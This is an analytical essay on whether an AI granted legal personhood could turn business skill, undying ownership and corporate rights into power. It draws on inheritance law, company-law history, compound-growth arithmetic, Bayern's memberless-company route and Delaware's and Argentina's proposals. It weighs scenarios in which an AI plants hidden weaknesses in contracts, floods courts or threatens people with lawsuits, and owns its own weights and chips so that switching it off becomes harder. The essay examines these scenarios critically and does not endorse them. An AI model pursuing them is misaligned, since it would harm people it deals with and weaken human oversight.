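Vending-Bench 2 also tests bargaining. Some of its suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one product and try to sell another. Andon Labs finds that the most successful models get good prices by continuing to negotiate or by looking for a better supplier. Real people have been tougher opponents. The office workers who got discounts and the reporters who emptied the vending machine kept talking until they found something that worked, which didn't require understanding the business.

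An AI with its own money would attract many people who try to trick it, including hostile ones. If thousands of companies ran on copies of one model, a trick that worked on one would probably work on the rest, whereas a human manager who falls for a fraud loses only one firm's money. The weakness could be fixed, but perhaps only after the first victims had discovered it.

Persuasion depends on the listener as much as on the speaker. AI forecasters can explain their predictions, which Hindustan Times considers useful for convincing decision-makers. But people also weigh who is speaking. A clerk who is physically present in Luna's shop sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back. He has the better reason, because going would leave the sales floor unattended.

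Yampolskiy makes the boldest claim about law. He expects a superintelligent lawyer to find loopholes that no official has noticed, such as a new way to avoid a tax. He compares them to what hackers call "zero-days", software flaws that the makers don't yet know about and so have had no days to fix. The American tax code runs to nearly 4,000 pages, or about 75,000 with official explanations and rulings, which is more than any one person can read. The same AI could also write contracts with hidden weaknesses that it could exploit later.

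The comparison makes the first step plausible. AI can read far more than a human lawyer and is already very good at finding flaws in code. According to Anthropic, a restricted version of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. Tax law, like code, is a large body of written rules that interact in ways their authors did not foresee.

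But a legal loophole, unlike a software flaw, works only if officials and judges accept it. A computer follows its code even if the result would horrify the programmer. Courts in many countries can disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to avoid tax, and a legislature can change the rule. An AI would also get much less practice at exploiting law than at exploiting software, because a hacker can try thousands of variations in a night, while a lawyer may wait years for a single ruling. It might still make a fortune before the legislature changed the rule, as human tax advisers sometimes do.

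Yampolskiy predicts a flood of lawsuits modelled on the denial-of-service attack, in which hackers send a website so many requests that it stops working. An AI could do the same to a court or an opponent by filing more claims than they could handle. He adds that most people have broken some law, if only by speeding, so an AI good at searching records could threaten almost everyone with legal action.

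A flood of lawsuits could work even if the claims were weak. Software makes lawsuits cheap to write, but the number of judges stays the same, and a small business may settle a hopeless claim because defending it would cost more. Courts have some protection, since they charge fees, dismiss weak claims and can restrict people who abuse the system. Yampolskiy assumes that a company can act as its own lawyer, but American federal courts generally require companies to appear through a licensed lawyer, who can face penalties for frivolous claims. Defendants could use AI to write their replies, though this would give judges even more to read. A human client with the same software could also flood the courts with lawsuits.

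### From good decisions to power

An AI better than any human at all six abilities would make the best use of its options, but its power would also depend on how many options it had and whether people went along with its choices. Luna could plan the perfect shop but would still need a landlord, a bank, suppliers, staff and customers.

A bank might decline to serve an AI, a supplier might demand payment in advance, and customers might prefer to buy from a human. Because an AI that pays well needs only one willing bank, such refusals work best when nearly everyone joins in, which is rare. They would be more likely to slow an unpopular AI than to stop it.

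Competition from other AIs may be a stronger check. One man in Texas built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, and he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Nobody can keep an ability to themselves for long when others can copy it with so little time and money. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A co-founder of Preseen expects AI to dominate the prediction markets soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If that happens, an AI trading there would gain little from being better than humans, since it would mostly be betting against other AIs.

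Opportunities are also scarce. The man who turned $35 into $1.94 million multiplied his money about 55,000 times in seven months. He almost certainly can't do it again, which would give him more than $100 billion, because someone has to take the other side of every bet, and people who are wrong aren't betting that much money. The same limit applies to any investor that profits from other people's mistakes, and the more it trades, the faster it uses those mistakes up.

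Luck also makes it hard to tell a good decision-maker from a very good one. If an AI chooses correctly 60% of the time and a human expert 55%, the human will still do better about a third of the time when each makes ten independent choices, but only about 1% of the time when each makes a thousand. A small advantage in judgement is therefore worth much more to someone who makes many small decisions than to someone who makes a few big ones.

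Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A client could ask the AI thousands of questions for the price of one human forecast. AI could therefore outperform the people it replaced on speed and volume without having better judgment.

Scale also helps. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, AI helpers that each take a share of a larger task. To add a thousand skilled workers, a human company would have to find, hire and train them, and they would bring their own ambitions. An AI can start copies as soon as it can pay for the computing power. Copies do cost money, as Luna's accounts show, but they don't form factions or leave for a competitor unless something has gone wrong with them.

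More AIs do not always make better decisions. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of the ten best bots was nearly level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Those bots varied in quality, so the result does not directly show how a thousand copies of the best one would perform. But identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would increase the amount of work done more than the quality of their judgement.

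How much rival AIs limit one another also depends on whether they compete. In one version of Andon Labs' simulation, several AIs run vending machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. Customers would benefit if AI-run companies behaved like that. But the simulation's rules also let the AIs trade and work together. If the strongest systems cooperated against everybody else, having many of them would protect people little more than having one.

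## What changes when a legal person does not die

Premise 2 is that an AI never has to pass its property and aims to a successor. This would matter because lawmakers have always been able to count on owners dying. A rich person's fortune usually goes to several heirs, who may quarrel over it, spend it or give it away. Governments often tax it too, at a top rate of 40% in both Britain and the United States. A family that paid 40% every 30 years would lose the equivalent of about 1.7% of its fortune a year. An owner who never died would avoid this tax, although rich families with good advisers already avoid much of it.

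Other rules depend on how long a person lives. American federal judges can serve for life, copyright in many countries lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and a widow may have the right to stay in a house until she dies. An office or right that an AI held on these terms would have no natural end. The same would be true of a life sentence, if an AI could be imprisoned.

Death also ends the power of people whom nobody can remove. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for nearly four decades, and the country became a democracy only after he died in 1975.

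Legislators could replace most of these rules with fixed dates. Britain already taxes many family trusts every ten years, at up to 6%, because a trust doesn't die and would otherwise escape inheritance tax. The fix is simple once lawmakers notice the problem, and they have had several centuries of experience with companies, which don't have to die either.

### Companies already outlive their members

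The best-known statement that companies do not die comes from a dispute over Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The college's trustees dismissed its president, John Wheelock, in 1815. The state legislature then amended the college's charter and authorised a new board, which reappointed him. The old trustees refused to accept this, and for a while there were two Dartmouths, each with its own students and teachers, according to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021).

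The old trustees sued, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court decided for them in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as an artificial being whose most important properties include "immortality" and "individuality". He meant that the law treats a long series of people as the same person, which lawyers call perpetual succession. When trustees retire or die, the college still owns its buildings and owes its debts.

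Marshall went on to say that immortality gave a corporation no more political power than it would give a human being. Boyle (2024), in *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, thinks later history proved this wrong, and points to the fights over corporate speech and campaign donations. (He credits the passage to Marshall's colleague Joseph Story.)

The court also held that the charter was a contract, which the state could not rewrite without the college's consent. American legislatures responded by reserving the power to amend the charters they granted. A legislature that created AI persons without reserving that power might have trouble changing the terms later.

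Companies are already legal persons that can last indefinitely, but the people who run them grow old, change their minds and make way for others with different ideas. Henry Ford's company outlived him, and his successors have run it differently. With an AI in charge, the legal person and the mind making its decisions might both last indefinitely.

### How earlier lawmakers dealt with undying owners

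Medieval English kings had to deal with an owner of this kind, the Church. A feudal lord profited when a tenant died. The heir paid to take over the land, the lord controlled it if the heir was a child, and it returned to him if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so the lord lost all three benefits. Lawyers called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand".

Edward I's statute of 1279 banned transfers of land to religious bodies and let the lord seize any land transferred anyway. Parliament extended the rule to towns and guilds in 1391. But kings sold exemptions, so in practice the ban worked more like a fee, and the Church remained one of the largest landowners in England until Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s and took their property. The Church's example supports both sides, because an owner that never died became very rich despite a law meant to prevent it, but its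 wealth did not protect it from a determined government.

The same fear shaped early American company law, as Brandeis (1933) explains in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*. He was dissenting from the Supreme Court's decision in *Liggett v. Lee* to strike down a Florida tax that rose with the number of shops a chain owned. States had once been wary of companies because people worried that companies would absorb capital and that "their perpetual life" might bring evils like those of mortmain.

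State legislatures therefore limited the size and life of companies. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. Until about 1875, charters generally ran for 20, 30 or 50 years. Most states also barred companies from owning shares in one another, which prevented anyone from building a group of companies under a single parent.

Brandeis writes that the leading industrial states gave up these limits because companies could register elsewhere. Nobody had shown that the fear was mistaken. New Jersey offered looser rules and collected the fees, and by 1904 the seven largest American trusts (the giant business combinations of the time) were all organised there. New York loosened its law in 1890, 1892 and 1901 to stop companies leaving. A limit on the life of AI persons could fail in the same way if one jurisdiction sold personhood with no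 time limit.

When Brandeis wrote, 200 companies controlled about a quarter of America's national wealth, and he thought some could dominate the state. He was right that removing the limits allowed enormous companies to form. But American governments later taxed, regulated and sometimes broke up such companies, so the concentration he described did not become permanent control.

### Thellusson's will

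Individuals have also tried to control property after death. English judges responded in the late seventeenth century with the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can delay the point when somebody definitely acquires the property. The traditional limit is the lifetime of someone alive when the gift takes effect, plus 21 years. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give the example of a gift in a will to the first of A's children to become a doctor. If no child of A is a doctor yet, the gift fails, because a child born later might qualify more than 21 years after A's death.

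The law could defeat this rule by accident if it treated an AI as a living person. The person making the gift can choose whose lives determine the period, and lawyers often name all the living descendants of a monarch to make the period as long as possible. If a lawyer could name an AI, the period might never end. An Irish judge rejected a similar approach in 1932, ruling that a man's dogs could not count because "lives" meant human lives. A court could rule the same way on AI, unless a statute had declared an AI equal to a human being for all purposes.

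The merchant Peter Thellusson stretched the rule in a different way. He died in 1797 and left most of his fortune, about £600,000, in a trust. The trustees were to reinvest all the income in land until his three sons and every grandson or later male descendant born or conceived in his lifetime had died. Only then would the eldest male descendants of the three sons divide it, so nobody in the family who was alive when he died could receive a share.

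The projected growth of the fortune alarmed the public. The Scottish Law Commission reports an estimate that £600,000 would become more than £19 million after 70 years at 5%. Other estimates went as high as £38 million. Land brought political influence, and one lord warned Parliament of "danger and injury" to the state if a single person came to own so much. The family went to court and lost, because the will complied with the rule against perpetuities.

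Parliament then passed the Accumulations Act 1800, with only three votes against in the House of Lords. From then on, a trust could add income to its capital only for limited periods, such as 21 years after the founder's death. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust carried on and became a test of the fears about it.

When the last of the nine named lives ended in 1856, the fortune came to little more than half a million pounds, so it had not grown in nearly 60 years. At 5%, £600,000 would have become only about £10.7 million in 59 years, because the last man died sooner than expected. Legal costs are the usual explanation for the gap, but most of it must have come from poor returns and other expenses. The litigation lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost roughly £150,000. If those costs were spread evenly over the period, they would come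 to about £850,000 with lost interest.

Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, adds that the law pushed trustees towards safe investments such as mortgages and bonds, and that trusts pay fees that ordinary owners avoid. By the time he wrote, twenty American states had abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts, mainly to attract business, and about $100 billion had moved to those states. England has since dropped its limit on accumulation for most trusts. The old limit would not have stopped an AI-run company from accumulating wealth, since it did not apply to trusts that companies set up, and a company can keep its profits indefinitely.

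### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year experiment

Benjamin Franklin's will set up a more generous version of the same idea, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen and relend the repayments. In *The Last Will and Testament of Benjamin Franklin*, he calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, when he expected it to reach £4,061,000.

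Franklin's sums were correct, but he admitted that he might have "too much flattered" himself in hoping that nothing would interrupt the plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* lists incompetence, unpaid loans, missing records and corruption among the things that interrupted it. In 1990 Boston had just over $4.6 million left and Philadelphia had $2.3 million. Bruce Yenawine, in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), puts the combined value a year later at $6.5 million, compared with the $36 million Franklin had predicted. He finds that managers in both cities failed to keep lending the money to individuals as Franklin had asked.

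The Thellusson and Franklin cases show that a fixed investment plan does badly when nobody looks after it, but they are weaker evidence about an owner who is still there to manage the money. Both men were dead and depended on living people who had little reason to share their aims. Thellusson's relatives wanted his trust to fail, and Franklin's managers had other things to do. An AI could watch its own investments every day, dismiss a careless manager and change a plan that had stopped working. Sitkoff quotes a trust lawyer who thinks the old fears "have proved groundless", but that doesn't show that an AI's long-term investments would be harmless.

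### The arithmetic of compound growth

Yampolskiy thinks an AI could hold investments for hundreds of years. He calculates that $1 million, growing for 150 years at the past century's rate of return, would become $1.6 trillion. The sum is correct at a return of about 10% a year, which is roughly what American shares have earned with dividends reinvested, before tax, fees and inflation.

The result depends heavily on that rate. At 5%, the million becomes about $1.5 billion in 150 years, and at 3% it becomes about $84 million. Inflation also reduces what the money can buy. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1.6 trillion would buy what $19 billion buys today, which is a great fortune but less than many living people have. American shares were among the best investments of the twentieth century, which nobody could have known at the start. Somebody who bought Russian shares in 1900 and kept them lost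 everything in the revolution.

A more basic problem is that the rest of the world would be growing too. Suppose that the world's wealth is $500 trillion, a round number chosen for illustration, and that it grows by 6% a year before inflation. After 150 years the AI's $1.6 trillion would be about one two-millionth of the total. To gain power over everyone else, an AI has to grow faster than the world does. Its share after *t* years is

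share = starting share × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

where *r* is the AI's yearly return after all its costs and *g* is the yearly growth of the world's wealth. If the two are equal, the share never changes, however long the AI lives. If the AI does slightly worse than the world, a longer life only makes it less important.

The table shows how long an AI would need if its wealth grew faster than the world's. An advantage of 2% means that the ratio of its wealth to the world's rises by 2% each year.

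| Yearly advantage over the world | From $1 million to 1% of world wealth | From $1 million to all of it | From $1 billion to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | Never |
| 2% | About 780 years | About 1,010 years | About 660 years |
| 20% | About 85 years | About 110 years | About 72 years |
| 100% (doubling) | About 22 years | About 29 years | About 19 years |

An AI would not need to own everything. One per cent of $500 trillion is $5 trillion, more than any person owns. But aiming for 1% instead of everything, or starting with a thousand times as much money, saves surprisingly little time. The size of the yearly advantage affects the time far more.

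Investments can earn more than the world's wealth grows, partly because most owners spend some of their income. An owner who reinvested everything, never died and never paid inheritance tax might therefore gain a 2% advantage without making any clever choices. Immortality helps most in this case, and the AI would still need about a thousand years. Avoiding a 40% inheritance tax every 30 years saves about 1.7% a year. Even if all of that counted as an advantage over the growth of the world's wealth, the AI would need nearly 1,200 years with that advantage alone.

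An AI that could double its share every year would own everything within 29 years. A human with the same talent could do that in one career, so the AI would not need immortality. Any advantage above about 49% a year would be enough to do it within 50 years.

Immortality therefore matters most between these extremes, where an AI is much better than other investors but would still need more than a human lifetime to acquire all the world's wealth. Very few investors have stayed that far ahead for decades. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, gained about 20% a year for roughly six decades. If the world's wealth grew at 6% a year, Buffett's annual advantage would be about 13%, and a million dollars would take around 160 years to grow into all of it. An AI version of Buffett could in principle keep investing that well the whole time, while his heirs might not match his record.

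Sitkoff writes that a trust can build up disproportionate wealth only if it outperforms all other investments, which he considers nearly impossible. That condition is too strict, since a fund that only beats the average will still grow relative to the rest. But he is right that a small head start and a long life are not enough to build up disproportionate wealth.

### Why such growth would slow down

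The formula treats the AI's advantage as constant, which becomes unrealistic as its share rises. An investor with $1 million can buy shares in a neglected company without affecting their price, but one with $5 trillion has to buy large parts of whole industries, and sellers will raise their prices when they notice. Buffett has often told his shareholders that Berkshire's size makes its early results impossible to repeat.

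The AI's growth also has a limit that skill cannot remove, because wealth that keeps growing faster than the world's must eventually shrink everyone else's. Suppose the world's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI has an advantage of 20%, so its wealth grows by 23.6%. While the AI owns 1% of the world, everyone else's wealth still grows by about 2.8% a year, and few people would notice. Once it owns 10%, that growth falls to 0.7%, and once it owns half, everyone else's wealth has to shrink by almost 18% a year. People would object long before then, while they still owned most of the world and presumably still controlled its armies and tax offices.

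The AI might instead create new wealth, by inventing medicines or cheaper energy, for example. Other people's wealth could then keep growing at 3%, but the world's total wealth would grow faster because the AI owned so much of it. By the time the AI owned half, world growth would be 13.3%, and the AI's advantage over the world would have fallen from 20% to about 9%. Its share would approach 100% without ever reaching it.

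People might tolerate this for much longer, since they would be getting richer every year even as their share of the economy shrank. The first kind of growth is the greater concern for someone who fears a violent takeover, and the second for someone who fears a gradual loss of influence.

### Whether an AI is immortal

Software has a great advantage over a body, because a perfect copy is as good as the original. But today's AI models are soon replaced. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran Anthropic's office shop in 2025, had several successors that were more capable by the end of 2026. OpenAI replaced its 4o model even though some users campaigned to keep it.

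An AI model can be retired without being destroyed. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A preserved model could be run again one day, but until then it doesn't invest or sign contracts, so being preserved doesn't make it more powerful.

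An AI also has to pay for chips, electricity and somebody to replace the chips when they fail if it is to stay in operation. If it had $1 million earning 5% a year and spent $50,000 a year on computing, its fortune would never grow. The same bill would barely slow the growth of a much larger fortune, but the AI would still need suppliers willing to serve it for centuries.

The record of companies suggests that it is hard for a legal person to last. Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt studied more than 25,000 companies listed on American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group had disappeared after roughly ten years, and older companies were as likely to disappear as young ones. At that rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would remain after 150 years. Many had merged with other companies rather than failed, so their property survived under someone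 else's control. But an AI that wanted to keep its aims would gain little from a merger that put another mind in charge.

A few businesses do last. The Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi traded for about 1,400 years before a larger construction company absorbed it in 2006, and it never came close to dominating Japan. The Dutch East India Company, which ruled territory, lasted less than 200 years. An AI might survive better than either because it wouldn't depend on the talents of each new generation, but it would still face wars, revolutions and changes in what people want to buy.

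Competition is a more serious problem for an immortal AI. Suppose an investment AI from 2026 kept itself running, unchanged, until 2126. Its aims would be the same, but it would probably lose to the newer systems it traded against. To keep up, it would have to improve itself or hand over to a better model, and either could change its aims. Developers still can't reliably control a new model's aims, and the old AI would face the same difficulty when choosing its successor.

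This puts premises 1 and 2 in tension. An AI probably has to keep improving to stay better than everyone else, but its aims may change as it does. Both premises could still hold, because an AI might become good enough at designing its successors to pass on its aims exactly. Unlike a parent, it could also test a thousand candidates before trusting one with its money. A system that took over within 30 years might not need a successor. But an AI that relies on centuries of slow growth would have to pass on its aims many times, and one failure could leave its fortune to a system with different aims.

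### What would count as the same AI

Whether an AI dies also depends on what the law counts as the AI. At least three answers are possible.

| What the law treats as the person | When it would die | Whether its aims would last |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | When nobody has a copy of the file | Mostly, but newer models would overtake it |
| One running copy | When somebody stops the program | Yes, but perhaps only for minutes |
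| A lineage of versions | When nobody makes another version | Only if each version passes them on |

Suppose an AI borrows $1 million in January and its developer retrains it in June. If the law defines the person as the set of weights, the borrower no longer exists and the lender has nobody to sue. A developer could cancel an AI's debts by changing a single weight. Under the same definition, if thousands of businesses ran identical copies of a model that anyone can download, the law would treat all the copies as one person, liable for every copy's debts.

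Treating every running copy as a separate person avoids that problem but creates many more persons, which would be absurd if each had a vote. Most of them would also be short-lived. For example, a copy could sign a ten-year lease and stop running the same day. Such an AI would be less permanent than a human tenant unless somebody kept the same copy running for years.

A lineage is the most practical choice for a lender, because the June version would still owe what the January version had borrowed. It is also very close to Marshall's 1819 description of a succession of individuals whom the law regards as one person. A lineage could last for centuries, but as with Dartmouth College, there is no guarantee that whoever is in charge a century from now will want what the founder wanted.

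A model's lineage can also branch. If a developer trained one model into two successors, one for trading shares and one for running shops, each could claim to be the original and to own its money. A court would have to choose between them or divide the money, much as it does when a person dies and leaves two children.

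## How an AI could use legal rights to gain power

Investing brilliantly for centuries would make an AI rich, but would not by itself give it control over people. Premise 3 is that legal personhood would let the AI turn its wealth into that control. Some rights would help by letting the AI do more, and others by making it harder for people to interfere.

| Right | What it would add to an AI's power | Juristic persons that already have it |
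|---|---|---|
| Owning property | It could keep its earnings and pay for its own computing | Companies, charities, churches, states |
| Making contracts | It could buy services and borrow money | The same bodies, through human managers |
| Hiring | It could act where software can't | Companies, charities, states |
| Suing | It could make others respect its property and contracts | Nearly all, including some rivers through guardians |
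| Speech | It could argue for its own interests and challenge laws that would silence it | American companies, and media companies in many countries |
| Political spending | It could buy influence over lawmakers | American and British companies, within limits |
| Founding companies | It could spread its assets across many owners and countries | Companies in most countries |
| Voting in public elections | It could help choose the government | Almost none |

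Property rights would give an AI the most security if it owned its weights and the chips it runs on. At present, a developer owns its model's weights and owns or rents the chips, so it can lawfully switch the model off at any time. If the AI owned both, anyone who switched it off against its will would be interfering with its property. Officials could still switch it off, but they would need legal grounds and perhaps a court order.

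Employees would let an AI act in the physical world, as Luna's clerks do in the San Francisco shop. Employees can also stand for office and sit on juries, which their employer cannot. But any of them could refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist what the company is doing.

The right to sue makes property rights and contracts enforceable. Without it, a supplier could take an AI's money and deliver nothing, with little risk. Lawsuits can also make political decisions more expensive. When Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall took legal action and eventually settled for about €1.4 billion. A company with no human behind it could bring a similar claim against a government that shut down its business. Germany closed its reactors anyway, but a poorer country facing such a claim might give in.

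Voting is the one right in the table that companies almost never have, but there are exceptions. Businesses in the City of London, the capital's financial district, appoint voters for local elections, and a few small towns in Delaware let companies vote if they own property there. In 2018, a property manager in Newark, Delaware, cast 31 votes in a local referendum through separate companies, and the city later changed its rules.

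### What *Citizens United* allows

The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling lets companies spend money independently to influence elections, for example on adverts urging people to vote for a candidate, if they do not coordinate with the campaign. Yampolskiy makes a common mistake in writing that it lets corporations make unrestricted donations to politicians. Congress banned companies from giving money to federal candidates in 1907, and that ban still stands. Many states do let companies give to candidates for state office, usually up to a limit.

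An AI-run company could still spend heavily on elections. Soon after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court ruled that groups that only spend independently of candidates, known as super PACs, could accept donations of any size. A company cannot donate directly to a member of Congress's campaign, but it can give $50 million to a super PAC that supports the member, who will know where the money came from.

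The ruling might not protect a company with no human owners, because the majority defended the speech of "associations of citizens". But the majority also stressed the public's interest in hearing arguments regardless of who makes them, and that reasoning could cover software. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on election spending by most foreigners, which would give lawmakers a precedent for restricting such companies.

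France has banned company donations to parties and candidates since 1995. Britain has long let companies that do business there give directly to parties, with no upper limit. An AI with the rights of a company would therefore have more freedom to donate to parties in Britain than in an American federal election.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern's route, which Yampolskiy's version of the objection relies on, would give software many of these rights without any new law. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners are called members. It has four steps:

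1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder and the company make an operating agreement, which is the contract that governs how an LLC works.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as a piece of software decides.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

If this works, the company can still own property and make contracts, but no human has the power to overrule the software. Bayern's example is a program that runs a Bitcoin vending machine business and hires people for the physical work. By Kurki's test, the software would then be a legal person in practice, though not formally.

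LoPucki developed the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He lists the rights the software would in effect acquire: privacy, property, contract, legal representation, equal protection of the laws, protection from unreasonable searches, free speech and perhaps political spending. Some of these would hinder an investigation. If police suspected an algorithmic entity of fraud, they might need a warrant to read its records.

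He worries most about its ability to found more companies. In the passages that Yampolskiy quotes, LoPucki writes that in some places a new company takes as little as an hour and $70 to set up. An algorithmic entity could form companies in three countries and put a copy of itself in charge of each. If a court then dissolved one and seized the assets of another, the third would carry on. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could create a company to carry out one illegal task and then close it. Punishing such companies raises separate problems, but officials would find it hard to keep track of even a solvent, law-abiding group of them.

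LoPucki also argues that governments could do little about it. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones were run by software. A company could also avoid a new rule by moving its registration to a more permissive state, as companies once did to escape the limits on corporate size that Brandeis described.

One permissive state might be enough for AI-run companies to gain recognition elsewhere. *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) points to the internal affairs doctrine, under which American courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal organisation. If Wyoming allowed companies with no members, for example, a court in Ohio would normally accept that they were validly organised. The European Union has a similar principle. In 1999, its highest court ruled that Denmark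 could not refuse to register a branch of an English company merely because the company's Danish owners had chosen England to avoid Denmark's stricter rules.

The doctrine, however, covers only a company's internal affairs. Ohio would have to accept the software as the company's manager, but it could still tax the company's business in the state, enforce its employment and consumer laws against the company, and prosecute the company for fraud.

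### Doubts about whether the route works

The weakest step is the founder's withdrawal. American LLC laws generally require a company with no members to dissolve, often after a grace period, which is 90 days under one widely used model law. Gervais and Nay note that some states allow an LLC to have no owner, for example when all partners have died. The grace period gives heirs time to decide what to do. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override the deadline in some states, because the law does not list the deadline among the rules that founders must keep. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts would be unlikely to read the law in a way its drafters never intended.

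A founder might try to avoid the problem by setting up two companies and making each the only member of the other. Each company would then have a member, though not a human one. A judge might accept this as complying with the letter of the law or treat it as a sham, and no well-known ruling settles the question.

Practical obstacles may matter more. The American tax authority requires a person's name before it gives a company a tax number, and banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open its account. A founder could supply a name and then leave, but somebody would have to lie or overlook the departure when the bank asked for an update. Gervais and Nay suggest that such a company could trade in digital currencies instead. It would then have trouble dealing with landlords, insurers and most of the ordinary economy.

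Bayern's route therefore suggests that company law has gaps, but it is weaker evidence that an AI could rely on them. An AI that held a large fortune this way would run a serious risk of losing it, because its ownership would depend on an untested reading of an LLC statute. A law that openly allowed AI-run companies would remove that risk, and two governments have proposed such laws.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

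More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or a Delaware business, that would have to provide enough money at the start and top it up as needed. The AIC could carry on any lawful business except banking.

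The scheme would run as a trial for 30 months, and each company could take part for up to 24 months. A committee of ten voting members, including the state's attorney general and chief justice, would decide which companies could join. An AIC could test its business only with other organisations, not individual customers, and would have to tell those organisations that the test was temporary.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a legal technology company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that software will soon trade on its own whatever the law says, and that if it does so through a registered company, people who deal with it will know whom to sue. If no American state offers such a company, they expect the business to move offshore, beyond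 the reach of any court.

They write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name. The member could also retrain the AI or dissolve the company at any time. The AI would therefore remain a tool by Kurki's test, even though it ran the business from day to day.

The draft would also block Bayern's route. An AIC with no member would dissolve automatically, and the operating agreement could not change that. One AIC could not be a member of another. The legislature would keep the power to amend or repeal the law for every AIC, a power American states began reserving after the Dartmouth College case.

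Two gaps in the draft are relevant to the existential-threat objection. The member may be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own that LLC. Someone could therefore try to make a company without human owners the member, although the committee could reject the application. The draft also does not ban political spending. An AIC would have to keep to its stated purpose, but it could do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to its business, and many companies would say that lobbying qualifies.

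These risks are small during a supervised trial, but they would grow if the legislature later made AICs permanent and dropped the committee. The terms of any permanent law therefore matter more than those of the trial.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' oversight committee, asked Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, for documents about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies. Comer fears that the plan would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also worries that hidden interests could use the state's rules to shut out competitors, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned of federal legislation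 to restrict such state plans.

Comer's complaint is mainly about liability and secrecy, not about AI taking control. He will also lose the chair in January, because the Democrats won the House in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming Democratic chairs have promised to investigate AI companies too.

Meyer's defence is that AI-run business is coming and that Delaware should regulate it in a limited setting, with some human control. Norm Ai executives concede in a background paper obtained by WHYY that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable". The state also has a financial motive. Company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

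Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft had still not reached the legislature on 19 November. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped develop the plan, told Delaware Public Media that the state's AI Commission still had questions about it. The legislature returns in January 2027.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Milei wrote in the *Financial Times* about "non-human corporations" that could operate without human employees, with AI agents or robots exercising independent judgement. The bill that his government sent to the Senate is more cautious, though people disagree about how much more. CNA reports that the human administrator of what the bill calls an "automated company" would have to supervise the results of any decisions made with AI.

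According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires instead read the original text as allowing AI agents to sit on company boards in place of people. Under either reading, the company would be the legal person, not the AI.

The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules written into software and recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that even these organisations would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations at its formation.

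A company's legal representative may be human and still have little control over it. More than 30 Argentine organisations have asked the Senate to delete both kinds of company from the bill. They argue that an automated company's only legal representative would be a figurehead, according to Minutouno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira*. A representative who signs whatever the software produces would satisfy the law without being a check on the AI. To supervise it properly, the representative would need the time and knowledge to judge its decisions, and the power to reverse them.

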